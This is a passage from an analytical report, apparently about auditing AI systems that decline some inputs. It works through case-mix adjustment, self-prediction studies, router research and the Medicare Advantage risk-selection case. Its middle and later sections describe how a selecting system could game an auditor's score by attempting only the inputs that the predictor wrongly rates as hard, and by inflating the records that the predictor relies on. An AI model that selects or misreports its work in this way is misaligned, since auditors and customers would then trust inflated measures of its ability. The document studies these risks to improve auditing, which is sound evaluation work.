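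The published correlations give a rough estimate of how much of the excess an auditor would miss. For Qwen3-1.7B trained on mathematics, they imply that its decisions correlate at about 0.40 with its own pass rate and 0.33 with OLMoE's, and the two pass rates correlate at 0.67. If an auditor predicts the system's pass rate from OLMoE's with the best-fitting straight line, then by the covariance formula given earlier, the adjustment removes 0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 0.40, or about 55%, of the excess and leaves about 4 of the 8.9 points. For Qwen3-4B trained on science, the same calculation shows the adjustment removing about a third of the excess and leaving about 4 of the 6.2 points.

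That estimate probably understates what a good pool of reference systems could do. The only comparison model was OLMoE, a small model that uses only about one billion of its parameters for each token. Its failures on harder problems give little information about which of those problems a better model could solve. A pool that included close relatives of the audited system might account for much more of its choices. But the calculation uses OLMoE's actual results on every problem, and a predictor that had to estimate those results from the text would do worse.

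Yang and colleagues also tried using one system's decisions for another. A policy trained for Qwen3-1.7B attempted 78.5% of a set of mathematics problems, almost exactly the share that model solved. The policy trained for Qwen3-8B attempted 89.2%, too many for the smaller model. But the policies for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B attempted nearly identical shares, and the researchers call this comparison only suggestive.

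### Predicting one's own behaviour

The strongest results in favour of private access come from tests of how well models predict their own behaviour in general, rather than their correctness. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about hypothetical responses, such as what the second character of their output would be, or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They fine-tuned each model on its own behaviour and a second model on the same number of examples of the first one's behaviour, then tested both on kinds of task that neither had trained on.

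Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% when Llama predicted it. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. The outside model's accuracy stopped improving after about 10,000 training examples.

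In a follow-up experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further fine-tuning, without training it on any new predictions about itself. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so they had partly adjusted to the change. A predictor trained on an old record cannot adjust in this way. If a developer updates a system between audits, the system's choices may therefore follow its new strengths while the auditor's predictor still reflects the old ones.

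It is doubtful how far these results extend to correctness. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model answers such questions by internally working out the start of its response and reading the property from it. This could work for the second character of a one-word answer. The models failed when the response was long, such as when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

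A model that could predict its own response exactly might still be unable to predict whether it was correct, because correctness also depends on the facts. The spread of its possible responses could be a clue, since a model that would give five different answers to the same question is probably guessing. Kadavath and others (2022) tested cross-prediction for correctness, and Binder and colleagues describe the results as mixed but generally positive.

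Another objection is that a model's predictions may fit its own behaviour best because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, even if it has no special access to its internal states. Song, Hu and Mahowald controlled for this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) by testing whether a model's answers to questions about language reflect its own internal word probabilities better than a nearly identical model's answers do. They found no evidence of such an advantage. They prompted models without fine-tuning them to predict themselves, so their result doesn't rule out what Binder and colleagues found after training.

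If the selecting system's advantage comes from similarity, a close relative, such as another model from the same family, should predict its successes almost as well as the system can. An auditor could then close most of the gap by choosing better reference systems. If the advantage comes from access to internal states, no choice of reference systems will close the gap completely.

### The record that an auditor lacks

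Most of these experiments trained the outside predictor on data that an auditor of a selecting system doesn't have. Xiao and colleagues trained their question-only predictors on the target system's results for about 10,000 questions, including the ones it got wrong. Ashuach and colleagues trained every probe on nine tenths of the questions in a dataset. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 30,000 examples of the target's behaviour. So where the outside predictor did as well as the system itself, the result shows what an outsider could learn from a complete record. An auditor would typically have much less data, with results only for the inputs the system attempted.

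Records from other systems might substitute for the target system's own. Xiao and colleagues tested their eight-system predictor on two models it had never trained on, Phi-3-mini and Qwen3-32B. Its AUC was about 0.88 for both, at least as good as that of predictors trained on each model's own record. However, the predictor was given the answers in this test, and a predictor can find many errors by checking answers without learning anything about the model that wrote them. The paper doesn't report the experiment an auditor would need, in which the predictor gets only the questions and has no results from the target system.

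The systems built by Yang and colleagues had the opposite advantage, because they trained on labels made from their own successes and failures. Their decisions may be specific to them only because of that training data, and an outside model trained on the same labels might have learned to make similar decisions. An auditor could ask a developer for any such labels, which would show how the system did on every training problem before it learned to decline.

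### Gaming or sensible specialisation

A system that mainly attempts inputs it handles unusually well will, like the Portuguese specialist, have a positive adjusted excess even if the auditor predicts general difficulty perfectly. Whether this counts as gaming depends on what happens to the declined inputs and what the developer claims about the score.

Letting a system choose its inputs can be useful when another system handles the rest. Yang and colleagues paired Qwen3-1.7B with the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B on 490 mathematics problems. Alone, the small model got 60% right and the large one 86%. When the small model chose 96 problems to hand to the large one, the pair got 73% right, compared with an expected 65% if the 96 had been picked at random. A customer who pays for each call to the large model gains 8 points from the small model's choices, so it would make little sense to treat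 them as cheating. They would be misleading only if the developer reported the small model's score on the problems it kept as a measure of its general ability.

An auditor can also look at which inputs a system declines. Under Yang and colleagues' rule, a system should delegate an input when the other system's chance of success exceeds its own by more than the cost of the call. In their science test, Qwen3-1.7B failed on 49.1% of the questions, made up of 29.9% that the larger Qwen3-32B could answer correctly and 19.2% that both models failed. A system following the rule would attempt that 19.2% itself, since delegating would add cost without producing a correct answer, while a system built to maximise its selective score would decline them. This check doesn't work where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, because a careful system would decline those questions too.

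Case-mix adjustment removes some of the incentive to decline such questions. If the reference systems almost always fail on an input, its expected score is near zero, so a system that attempts it and fails falls only slightly below expectation. But the adjusted excess is an average, so a system can still raise it by attempting only the inputs where its lead is largest. Suppose a system beats the reference by 40 points on 100 requests and by 10 points on another 400. If it attempts only the first group, its adjusted excess is 40 points and it produces 40 more successes than the reference would on the same requests. If it attempts both groups, its adjusted excess falls to 16 points but the extra successes rise to 80. An auditor who reports the total as well as the average would show that the second policy is more useful.

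## What happens when the selecting system is more capable than the auditor's model?

If the selecting system can work out things about an input that the auditor's model can't, case-mix adjustment removes only part of the advantage the system gains by choosing. Under simple assumptions, the share it removes is the auditor's R squared for difficulty divided by the system's. This could easily happen, because the system under audit may be stronger than any model the auditor can run.

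### One text, two readers

Consider two arithmetic problems:

- 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 99/100
- 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 × … × 99/100

In the first problem, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, so the answer is 1/100. The second has no such shortcut, so a solver has to work through 50 fractions. A model that has learned to look for cancelling can recognise the first problem as easy, but one that hasn't will probably rate both as equally hard, even though both models are given the same text.

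Saving the full input is therefore not enough. The proof that scores are missing at random compares inputs with identical text, but a real predictor groups inputs by the features it can recognise. The weaker model puts these two products in one category, as it would two billing questions.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a way to measure the difference. In standard information theory, an encrypted message contains as much information as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Xu and colleagues instead limit the observer to a set of prediction rules, V, which they call a *predictive family*. For an auditor, V might contain every difficulty predictor that a particular model could become through training. The *usable information* that an input X gives about an outcome Y is

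I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty any rule in V can achieve using the input, and H_V(Y) is the lowest any rule in V can achieve without it. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the rule gave to the actual outcome, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties.

Suppose half the products in a workload cancel and half don't, and the reference systems solve 90% of the first kind and 50% of the second, the same rates as in the billing example. A model that can't distinguish the two kinds does best by predicting 0.7 every time, for an average penalty of 0.88 bits. It could do that without reading the problems, so its usable information is zero. A model that can distinguish them predicts 0.9 and 0.5, for an average penalty of 0.73 bits, and so gets 0.15 bits of usable information from the same text. An ordinary system that attempts only the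 products that cancel therefore gains 20 points, and an auditor with the weaker model removes none of that gain.

The result is different if the reference systems don't know the shortcut either, because both kinds of problem are then equally hard for them. Like the Portuguese specialist, a selecting system that knows the shortcut has a real advantage on the problems that cancel.

Processing an input can increase its usable information, as decrypting a message does, even though in standard information theory processing can never add information. The same should apply to a system that works on a problem before deciding whether to attempt it. A few pages of reasoning may make it obvious that the problem is easy, but a predictor that reads the question once doesn't have that reasoning to draw on. A system with time to think can therefore have more usable information than an identical model without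 that time.

How well the adjustment works depends on the information that the system has and the auditor lacks. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines a conditional version of usable information, which measures how much one variable helps to predict an outcome beyond what another already provides. If the system's decisions don't help to predict success once the auditor's prediction is known, the adjustment fully accounts for the system's selection.

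Usable information can also be measured for a single input, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes. It is negative when a model would have predicted better by ignoring the input. A predictor can therefore have plenty of usable information about a whole workload and still be wrong about the inputs that a system prefers.

### Race in X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard neural networks to identify patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists generally believe is almost impossible. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. They also performed well on X-rays from datasets they hadn't been trained on.

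Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find the cue the networks were using. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and recorded diagnoses reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, diagnoses and body build reached 0.65. The networks still worked without information about bone density, and a ninth of the image was usually almost as good as the whole. They even worked on images filtered so heavily that no anatomy was visible. The researchers could not identify any image feature that explained the result.

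A cue like this could affect an audit. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier work in which chest X-ray models wrongly labelled Black and female patients as healthy more often than white and male patients. A diagnostic system that declines the scans it is likely to get wrong might therefore decline more scans of Black patients. If the records left out race, a human auditor looking at the scans could not see this pattern or adjust for it.

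In this case, the auditor could train a similar network, since the networks had an advantage over people, not over other networks. But failing to find a cue is weak evidence that it isn't there. In a study by Jabbour and others, a model predicted race from 1,296 patients' chest X-rays with an AUC of only 0.66, and Gichoya and colleagues suggest that its training method may be the reason. Anyone relying on that model would have concluded that X-rays reveal little about race.

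Some other kinds of medical images reveal race less clearly. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos but were much less successful with race. Its experiments suggest that even this weaker result came from known medical differences between the groups.

### How much of the advantage remains

R squared is a natural way to compare what the system and the auditor can predict. Xu and colleagues show that, for linear models with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, usable information equals R squared times the variance of the outcome.

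As before, d is the probability that an ordinary system succeeds on an input. Its standard deviation across the workload is s. The selecting system's best estimate of d is a, and the auditor's is m. R²_S and R²_A are the shares of the variation in d that a and m explain, respectively. Both measure how well the estimates predict difficulty, so luck in individual results doesn't lower them.

Suppose the system attempts the inputs with the highest values of a, and that d, a and m are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and any relationship between them is a straight line. The average of a on the attempted inputs then exceeds its overall average by λ standard deviations. The factor λ depends only on coverage. It is the height of the standard normal curve at the cutoff divided by the coverage, or about 0.80 at 50% coverage and 1.75 at 10%. The standard deviation of a is s ×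 √R²_S, and because a is the best estimate of d, the true success probability rises by the same amount:

advantage from selection = λ × s × √R²_S

Now suppose that the system knows everything the auditor's model knows, and more. The auditor's estimate is then a less informed version of the system's, and the covariance of m and a is equal to the variance of m, which is R²_A × s². The variance of a is R²_S × s². Dividing the first by the second shows how much m rises, on average, for each point that a rises:

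share of the advantage removed = R²_A ÷ R²_S

If the auditor's R squared is 0.3 and the system's is 0.5, the adjustment removes 60% of the advantage. The table shows the result in percentage points when s is 0.2, as in the billing example.

| Coverage | Selection adds | Adjustment removes | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 11.3 | 6.8 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 24.8 | 14.9 | 9.9 |

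The share removed is the same in every row, but the remaining error again grows as coverage falls.

Measured against actual successes and failures, with an average success rate of 70%, the two R squared values would be about 0.06 and 0.10. Their ratio would still be 0.6, because luck lowers both by the same factor.

The auditor can measure the predictor's R squared but usually can't measure the system's. The auditor can still calculate the worst case, in which the system knows the exact difficulty of every input. At 50% coverage, selection would then add 16.0 points to the score. Adjusting with a predictor whose R squared is 0.3 would remove 4.8 of those points and leave 11.2, which is the largest error these assumptions allow with this predictor at that coverage.

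The normal distribution is only an approximation, since a probability can't exceed 1. With an average of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a normal curve puts about 7% of inputs above 1. This matters most at 10% coverage, where the system attempts only inputs from the top of the distribution, so the last row is a rough estimate. The ratio doesn't require a normal distribution, only that the average of m rise linearly with a. It holds exactly in the earlier billing example, where the distribution isn't normal and the predictor that removed 36% of the excess had an R squared for difficulty of 0.36.

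The calculation also assumes that both estimates are the best possible with the information available, that the system chooses only by its estimate, and that its answers are no better than an ordinary system's. A more capable system will probably give better answers too, and the auditor couldn't separate that real improvement from the 4.5 points using the score alone.

The ratio doesn't apply when the auditor's model has all the information the system has, and more. The system's choice then adds nothing to the auditor's prediction, so the adjustment removes the whole advantage from selection. If the two R squared values were swapped, with 0.5 for the auditor and 0.3 for the system, selection at 50% coverage would add 8.7 points and the adjustment would remove all of them.

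An auditor can also predict difficulty better than the system overall and still miss something that the system uses. Suppose the auditor is still at 0.5 and the system at 0.3, but 0.1 of the system's 0.3 comes from a private cue, unrelated to anything the auditor's model can detect. They then share only 0.2, so the adjustment removes two thirds (0.2 ÷ 0.3) of the advantage, which is 5.8 of the 8.7 points, and leaves 2.9.

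Most real pairs of models are probably like this last one, since a strong model is unlikely to have learned every pattern a weaker one has. The general rule is to divide the part of difficulty that both models can predict by the part that the selecting system can predict.

### Small predictors and large targets

The best recent data on unequal pairs come from research on *routers*, programs that send each request to the language model most likely to handle it well at a reasonable cost. *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026), from the chip company NVIDIA, tests whether open models can predict when stronger, closed models will succeed. The researchers gave each question to an open model, recorded its internal activations before it began answering, and trained a classifier on them to predict whether another model would answer correctly. The table shows the AUC for three of the eleven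 target models.

| Model that reads the question | Predicting GPT-5 | Predicting Gemini 2.5 Pro | Predicting Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.793 | 0.739 | 0.859 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.804 | 0.748 | 0.865 |
| Nemotron-Nano-30B | 0.787 | 0.735 | 0.850 |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 0.827 | 0.775 | 0.899 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.837 | 0.786 | 0.901 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.844 | 0.798 | 0.906 |

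The larger model was better in each family, but the choice of family often mattered more. Qwen3.5-35B beat both gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron-Super-120B on all eleven targets, though it has less than a third as many parameters as either. An auditor without access to the largest models can still get fairly good predictions by choosing the right small model.

These AUCs are probably inflated because they pool ten benchmarks. The classifiers also trained on about 8,000 of each target's own results, which an auditor usually doesn't have.

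The size of the model reading the questions made even less difference in *Routing Without Embeddings* (2026). Lu, Zhang and colleagues tried models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found little improvement in the router's accuracy. They then replaced the models with 128 text patterns that detect things like punctuation, capital letters and formal notation. A router using these patterns got 76.43% of questions right on average, compared with 76.41% for the best router that used a neural network to read the question and 73.50% for always using the best single model.

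The flat results could mean that small models already extract everything in a question that affects success, or that all these models pick up only fairly shallow features, such as topic and format. Detecting that a question contains fractions, for example, wouldn't show whether they cancel. Routing accuracy is also a poor test of how well a predictor measures general difficulty, because the router's choice doesn't affect accuracy on questions that every available model would fail. The flat results therefore don't show that a stronger selecting system has no extra information.

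Milios and Pal (2026), in *Scout Before You Route*, used small models to predict the success and answer length of larger reasoning models. The savings from predicting length hardly changed as the small model grew from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters. Predicting success was harder. When they routed each problem, regardless of cost, to the model with the highest predicted chance of success, the router did slightly worse than the best single model on seven of nine datasets, by 0.2 to 2.7 points. Its predictions weren't good enough to find the problems on which another model would have beaten the best one. A selecting system with unusual strengths could gain from such differences between models.

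Success may also become harder to predict when a system spends more time reasoning. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics at three levels of reasoning. The model's success rate rose from 86.6% at the lowest level to 92.0% at the highest. Over the same range, the AUC of a linear probe that read the model's activations before it answered fell from 0.78 to 0.64, and the AUC of a predictor based on word counts fell from 0.68 to 0.58. A more flexible probe recovered much of the loss, reaching 0.76 at the highest level. There was no steady decline on programming problems.

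Their results on a set of competition problems allow a rough estimate of the R squared ratio, if the internal probe stands for what the system can predict before it starts and the word counts stand for a simple auditor. The probe's rank correlation with the system's success rate was 0.58 at the lowest reasoning level and 0.40 at the highest. For the word counts, it was 0.42 and 0.25. Dividing the word counts' squared correlation by the probe's suggests that the auditor would remove about 52% of the advantage at the lowest level and 39% at the highest. The share falls because the word counts' correlation dropped proportionally more than the probe's. The estimate treats rank correlations as ordinary ones and assumes that the probe captures everything in the word counts and that the system decides what to attempt before it starts to reason. If the system could reason first, it would probably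 know much more than the probe captures.

In the same study, the correlation between human difficulty and the difficulty that the probe predicted for the model fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45 as reasoning increased. So if auditors define difficulty by how well people do, their labels become a worse guide to what is hard for a system as it reasons more.

Two smaller pieces of evidence differ on whether more capable models are harder to predict. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), language models bet on whether other models would answer questions correctly. They were good at predicting the failures of older, weaker models, but mediocre at predicting whether current ones would solve hard questions. There were few hard questions, and the paper describes the result as exploratory. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts models' missing benchmark scores from their other scores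 and finds no statistically significant link between a model's size and how predictable it is. That result concerns scores on whole benchmarks, which can be predictable even when individual answers aren't.

### Learning from stronger systems' records

A weak model trained on strong systems' records could learn which kinds of problems they usually get right, even if it can't solve those problems itself. Similarly, a teacher who has marked an exam for years may know which questions the best students miss, including some that the teacher would also miss. The NVIDIA experiments support this, and so does the work of Xiao and colleagues, whose 8-billion-parameter predictor predicted whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct better than Llama3-70B's own confidence did.

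Training on records can even teach a model a cue that nobody has described. Gichoya and colleagues gave their networks only X-rays and each patient's race, without telling them what to look for. Given enough products of fractions, each with a record of whether strong systems solved it, a predictor might learn to recognise the ones that cancel. But it can learn only patterns that its predictive family can represent, and only if there are enough examples. Xu and colleagues point out that a larger family isn't always better, because it can overfit.

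Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, but the two results below have little bearing on case-mix adjustment, since a difficulty predictor has no solution to check. *Hard2Verify* (2025) finds that models judge the steps of their own advanced mathematical solutions correctly more often than they write correct steps, and suggests that a checker may not need to be as strong as the system it checks. However, *Variation in Verification* (2025) finds that checkers miss more wrong answers from stronger models, whose mistakes are less obvious.

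The records also need to come from systems about as capable as the selecting system. Suppose the auditor has records from 20 reference systems, all with an IRT ability of 0, and the selecting system has an ability of 5. Two inputs have difficulties of 4 and 6. Each reference system has a 1.8% chance of solving the first and a 0.2% chance of solving the second, so most likely none of the 20 solves either, and the auditor has no evidence that one is harder than the other. The selecting system's chances are 73% and 27%. If it attempts inputs like the first and declines those like the second, the auditor can't detect this with a predictor trained on these records. Adding more inputs of the same kinds would improve the predictor only slowly, because the reference systems so rarely succeed. Adding a few systems with abilities near 5 would reveal the difference much faster.

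An auditor's model that is as capable as the selecting system may still misjudge difficulty, because equally capable systems can differ in which tasks are hard for them. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) reports that a difficulty estimator built on one language model's internal states is notably less accurate when applied to other models. Part of that drop probably comes from differences in how models represent text. An estimator that always uses the same model to represent questions avoids that problem.

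Milios and Pal added a new target more successfully. They predicted its success by adjusting the average prediction for the other models with two numbers, which they estimated from a few of the new model's own results. They adjusted the length predictions in a similar way. With only 10 labelled problems, the router cut costs by 19% to 27% on four of five datasets, compared with assuming a typical answer length for each model. This method would fail for the Portuguese specialist, as would the IRT method that estimates only a system's ability from its own results. The savings also depend on the length predictions, so they don't show how accurate the success predictions were.

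A change in how systems work can make older records misleading. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether language-model judges can estimate the ability of newer models from their solutions to easy problems. The researchers grouped models by half-year of release and used each group as a reference for the next. A judge compared pairs of correct solutions to problems that the three strongest reference models had all solved. The researchers checked the judge's ability estimates against IRT abilities measured on harder problems.

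For 16 models released from late 2025 to early 2026, the judges' estimates had an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 when every new model was assigned the reference group's average ability. The judges' error didn't grow with a new model's lead over the strongest reference model. In the four fields tested, the slopes of error against lead ranged from −0.12 to 0.10, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. The error did grow for the other methods, which scored solutions one at a time or used text features and embeddings.

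But when the first reasoning models appeared in early 2025, the judges had only older models as references, and they underrated five reasoning models' mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 IRT units. In the one-parameter model, an error of that size means predicting a 5% to 11% chance of success when the true chance is 50%. Hiding the models' reasoning from the judges roughly halved the squared error, though that improvement could be due to chance.

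The steady accuracy in the later period is encouraging, but the study measured each model's lead over the reference models, not the judge. It also estimated overall ability from completed solutions. It therefore didn't test whether a weaker model can predict which individual inputs a stronger system will get right, which is what case-mix adjustment requires.

The failure in early 2025 still matters to an auditor who uses estimated ability to set the expected score. If the estimate is two or three units too low, the expected score will be far too low, and the system will appear to beat expectations even if it has no real lead over systems of its own kind. The first system of a new kind is the hardest to audit this way, because there are no comparable records from outside systems. Its developer may be the only one with suitable results, from earlier versions or from the system itself.

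## Can a system exploit the errors of a predictor it is scored against?

A system can exploit the predictor's errors if it can tell which inputs are easier than the predictor estimates. By choosing those inputs, it can beat its expected score by more than it could if the auditor had used only hand-coded categories. Requiring a minimum coverage or keeping the predictor secret limits this gain, but neither removes it.

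The calculations so far assumed that a system attempts whatever looks easy to it. Such a system benefits from the predictor's errors only by accident. But if a developer trains the system to raise its adjusted score, the training steers it towards requests that it can do and the predictor rates as hard. A success adds 0.5 to the excess if the predictor gave the request a 0.5 probability of success, but only 0.1 if the predictor gave it 0.9.

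A system can exploit the predictor's errors without anyone intending it. A developer who tries twenty rules for declining requests and keeps the one with the best adjusted score is partly selecting for rules whose scores are raised by those errors.

### Easy requests that look hard

The predictor that sorts 80% of the billing requests correctly puts the 1,000 requests into two piles. Splitting each pile by true difficulty gives four groups. The table shows how an ordinary system would do on each group.

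| True difficulty | Predictor's pile | Requests | Success rate | Predicted | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | hard | 100 | 0.90 | 0.58 | +32 points |
| Easy | easy | 400 | 0.90 | 0.82 | +8 points |
| Hard | hard | 400 | 0.50 | 0.58 | −8 points |
| Hard | easy | 100 | 0.50 | 0.82 | −32 points |

A system that attempts only the 100 requests in the top row scores 0.9 against an expected 0.58, an excess of 32 points. If the auditor had adjusted only for the category "billing question", the expected score would have been 0.7 and the excess 20 points, so the more detailed adjustment makes this system look better.

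To do this, the system needs to know both what the predictor will predict and which requests are easy. With only a copy of the predictor, it gains nothing, because requests in the "hard" pile succeed 58% of the time, as predicted. If it can recognise easy requests but knows nothing about the predictor, it picks from both of the top rows and has an excess of 12.8 points.

The system can gain the 32 points only at 10% coverage. To attempt more requests, it has to add ones with a smaller excess. At 50% coverage, its best choice is to attempt all 500 easy requests, for an average excess of (100 × 32 + 400 × 8) ÷ 500 = 12.8 points. The next table gives the highest possible excess, in percentage points, at several levels of coverage.

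| Coverage | Category only | Predictor, system knows difficulty | Predictor, system also knows its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.0 | 12.8 | 32.0 |
| 20% | 20.0 | 12.8 | 20.0 |
| 50% | 20.0 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.4 | 3.6 |

An auditor who requires at least 50% coverage therefore cuts the largest possible excess from 32 points to 12.8. At exactly 50%, knowing the predictor's errors doesn't help the system, because it has to attempt every easy request anyway. Against a system that knows the errors, this predictor improves on the category only between 20% and 80% coverage. At 90%, the category does slightly better, because the system can decline only the 100 hard requests that the predictor rates as easy.

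A coverage floor limits the excess with any predictor. The earlier formula gives the remaining excess as ρ × σ × √((1 − coverage) ÷ coverage), where the correlation ρ can't be more than 1. At 50% coverage or above, an ordinary system therefore can't gain more than σ, the typical size of the predictor's errors (16 points here), however it chooses requests. The limit holds even if the auditor doesn't know where those errors are.

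But some systems have good reason to decline most of their inputs, such as a medical system that passes every doubtful scan to a doctor. Forcing such a system to attempt half of its inputs in real use could do harm, so the auditor may have to apply the floor only in a test.

### What insurers did when Medicare improved its formula

The best-documented case of this kind of selection comes from Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Members can stay in the traditional programme, where the government pays for each service, or join a private Medicare Advantage plan, which receives a fixed payment for each member. Plans must accept everyone in their area who applies, but they can influence who applies, for example through advertising and the benefits they offer.

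Before 2004, Medicare's payments to plans depended mostly on facts such as age and sex, which explained only about 1% of the variation in people's costs. Plans attracted healthy people and received more than those people would have cost the traditional programme. In 2004 Medicare began to phase in a formula with 70 categories of disease, which explained 11% of the variation. Brown, Duggan and colleagues (2014) studied how the plans responded in *How Does Risk Selection Respond to Risk Adjustment?*

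They cite research suggesting that insurers could predict at least 20% to 25% of the variation in people's costs. By the R squared rule from the previous section, the new formula should have removed up to about half of the insurers' advantage, compared with less than a tenth under the old one. But that rule assumes that insurers keep choosing people by expected cost. Once the payment depends on disease, an insurer earns more by looking for people who are cheap for their risk score, which is the formula's estimate of their cost.

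Brown and colleagues illustrate this with three equally common kinds of people. A healthy person costs 5, a person whose cancer is in remission costs 6, and a person in cancer treatment costs 13. Without risk adjustment, the government pays the average, 8, for everyone. Insurers look for healthy people, and the government overpays by 3 for each. With risk adjustment, it pays 5 for a healthy person and 9.5 for anyone in remission or treatment. Insurers now look for people in remission, and the overpayment rises to 3.5.

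The result depends on how much costs vary within the cancer category. If the two cancer groups cost 7 and 12, the overpayment falls to 2.5. In Medicare's data, costs varied much more among people with high risk scores than among healthy people, so insurers had more to gain by choosing among sick people.

To test this, the researchers used a national survey of about 11,000 Medicare members a year from 1994 to 2006, linked to their medical claims. Plans didn't report their members' costs, so the researchers looked at people who spent a full year in the traditional programme and compared those who then joined a plan with those who stayed. For the years before the new formula existed, they calculated what each person's risk score would have been under it. The table shows how joiners differed from stayers before 2004, and how much that difference changed afterwards. A risk score of 1 is roughly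 average.

| Joiners compared with stayers | Before 2004 | Change from 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the year before joining | −$2,847 | −$173 |
| Risk score | −0.305 | +0.106 |
| Cost among people with equal risk scores | +$172 | −$1,218 |

The first change and the $172 are too small to distinguish from zero. Joiners therefore cost about as little as before, but their risk scores rose, so insurers were paid more for them. The bottom row also shows that the new formula would have predicted the earlier joiners' costs well. It started to overestimate joiners' costs only after it was used to pay insurers.

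These estimates are imprecise. The later period includes fewer than 500 joiners, and the changes in the lower two rows are only about twice their standard errors.

The researchers also found signs that enrolment followed the formula's mistakes. One of its categories combined breast, prostate and colorectal cancer, although breast cancer costs about $1,900 a year less to treat than prostate cancer. After 2004, women in this category became more likely to join a plan, but men didn't. The researchers then split the ten largest disease categories by sex into 20 groups. From 2004, people in groups that the formula overpaid for were more likely to join a plan. This pattern didn't appear before 2004, when those errors didn't affect payments.

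It is less certain that total overpayments rose. Brown and colleagues did not know plan members' costs, so they used deaths as a substitute. Plan members were less likely to die than other people with the same risk score, and this gap was about 0.6 percentage points wider under the new formula than under the old one. From this they estimate that overpayments rose by $317 per member per year, when average spending was about $8,400. They also give a total increase of $736 to $988, but most of that comes from across-the-board payment rises unrelated to selection. In their abstract, they claim only that there is "no evidence that overpayments were on net reduced."

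### Evidence that selection fell

By contrast, Newhouse, Price and colleagues (2015) found in *How Much Favorable Selection Is Left in Medicare Advantage?* that the reforms Medicare introduced from 2004 markedly reduced overpayments due to selection. They also argue that at least some of the remaining selection probably comes from fixed differences between private plans and the traditional programme, not from new strategies by insurers.

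The two findings may partly reflect different periods and policies. The new formula determined only 30% of the risk score in 2004 and didn't fully replace the old one until 2007, after Brown and colleagues' data end. The reforms also ended members' freedom to leave a plan at any time, so the formula may not account for all of the improvement. Brown and colleagues suggest that selection might also have fallen later because payments rose. By 2007 to 2009, Medicare was paying plans 13% to 14% more than traditional Medicare costs even without any selection, so plans could profit from almost anyone and had less reason to be selective.

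Selection still appears to be expensive. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, estimates that Medicare will pay $76 billion more for plan members in 2026 than they would have cost in the traditional programme. In *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), MedPAC attributes $57 billion of this to selection. It notes that this can happen without any effort by insurers, for instance if people who rarely see a doctor are more willing to accept a plan's restrictions.

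In *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage*, Bozzi, Caplan and colleagues (2026) object that MedPAC's March 2025 report and other studies rely on people who switched from the traditional programme, only about a third of plan members. The researchers work for Humana, an insurer that sells these plans, but their objection is reasonable and also applies to much of Brown and colleagues' evidence.

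The Medicare evidence gives fairly good reason to expect that systems will choose tasks based on whatever the adjustment misses, but much weaker reason to expect that a better adjustment will do more harm than good overall. Exploitation could be easier for an AI system than for an insurer, because an insurer must spend money to attract the people it wants, while the system already reads every request and can decline the ones it doesn't want.

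An ordinary coverage floor would not have stopped the insurers, because they already had to accept everyone who applied and could only influence who applied. An AI developer could similarly advertise a service to customers whose requests are easier than they look. The system could then attempt every request it received and still benefit from selection. The auditor can prevent this by choosing the workload on which coverage is measured.

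### Inflating the record

Insurers can also raise the payments they receive by changing the information the formula uses. A member's risk score depends on recorded diagnoses, and plans record more of them than the traditional programme would for the same person. For example, a plan might record "diabetes with complications" where a doctor in the traditional programme would record only "diabetes". Some of the extra diagnoses are accurate and some are fraudulent.

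MedPAC projects that this will make plan members' risk scores about 10% too high in 2026. Medicare cuts the scores by 5.9% to compensate, which leaves them about 4% too high, at a cost of $22 billion. Arnold Ventures (2026), a foundation, cites MedPAC's finding that about half of the inflation comes from health assessments and plans' searches of old medical records for diagnoses.

The size of the problem is disputed. Leaders of the agency that runs Medicare put the difference in coding at only 1.5% to 2%, in an analysis cited in *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for these plans.

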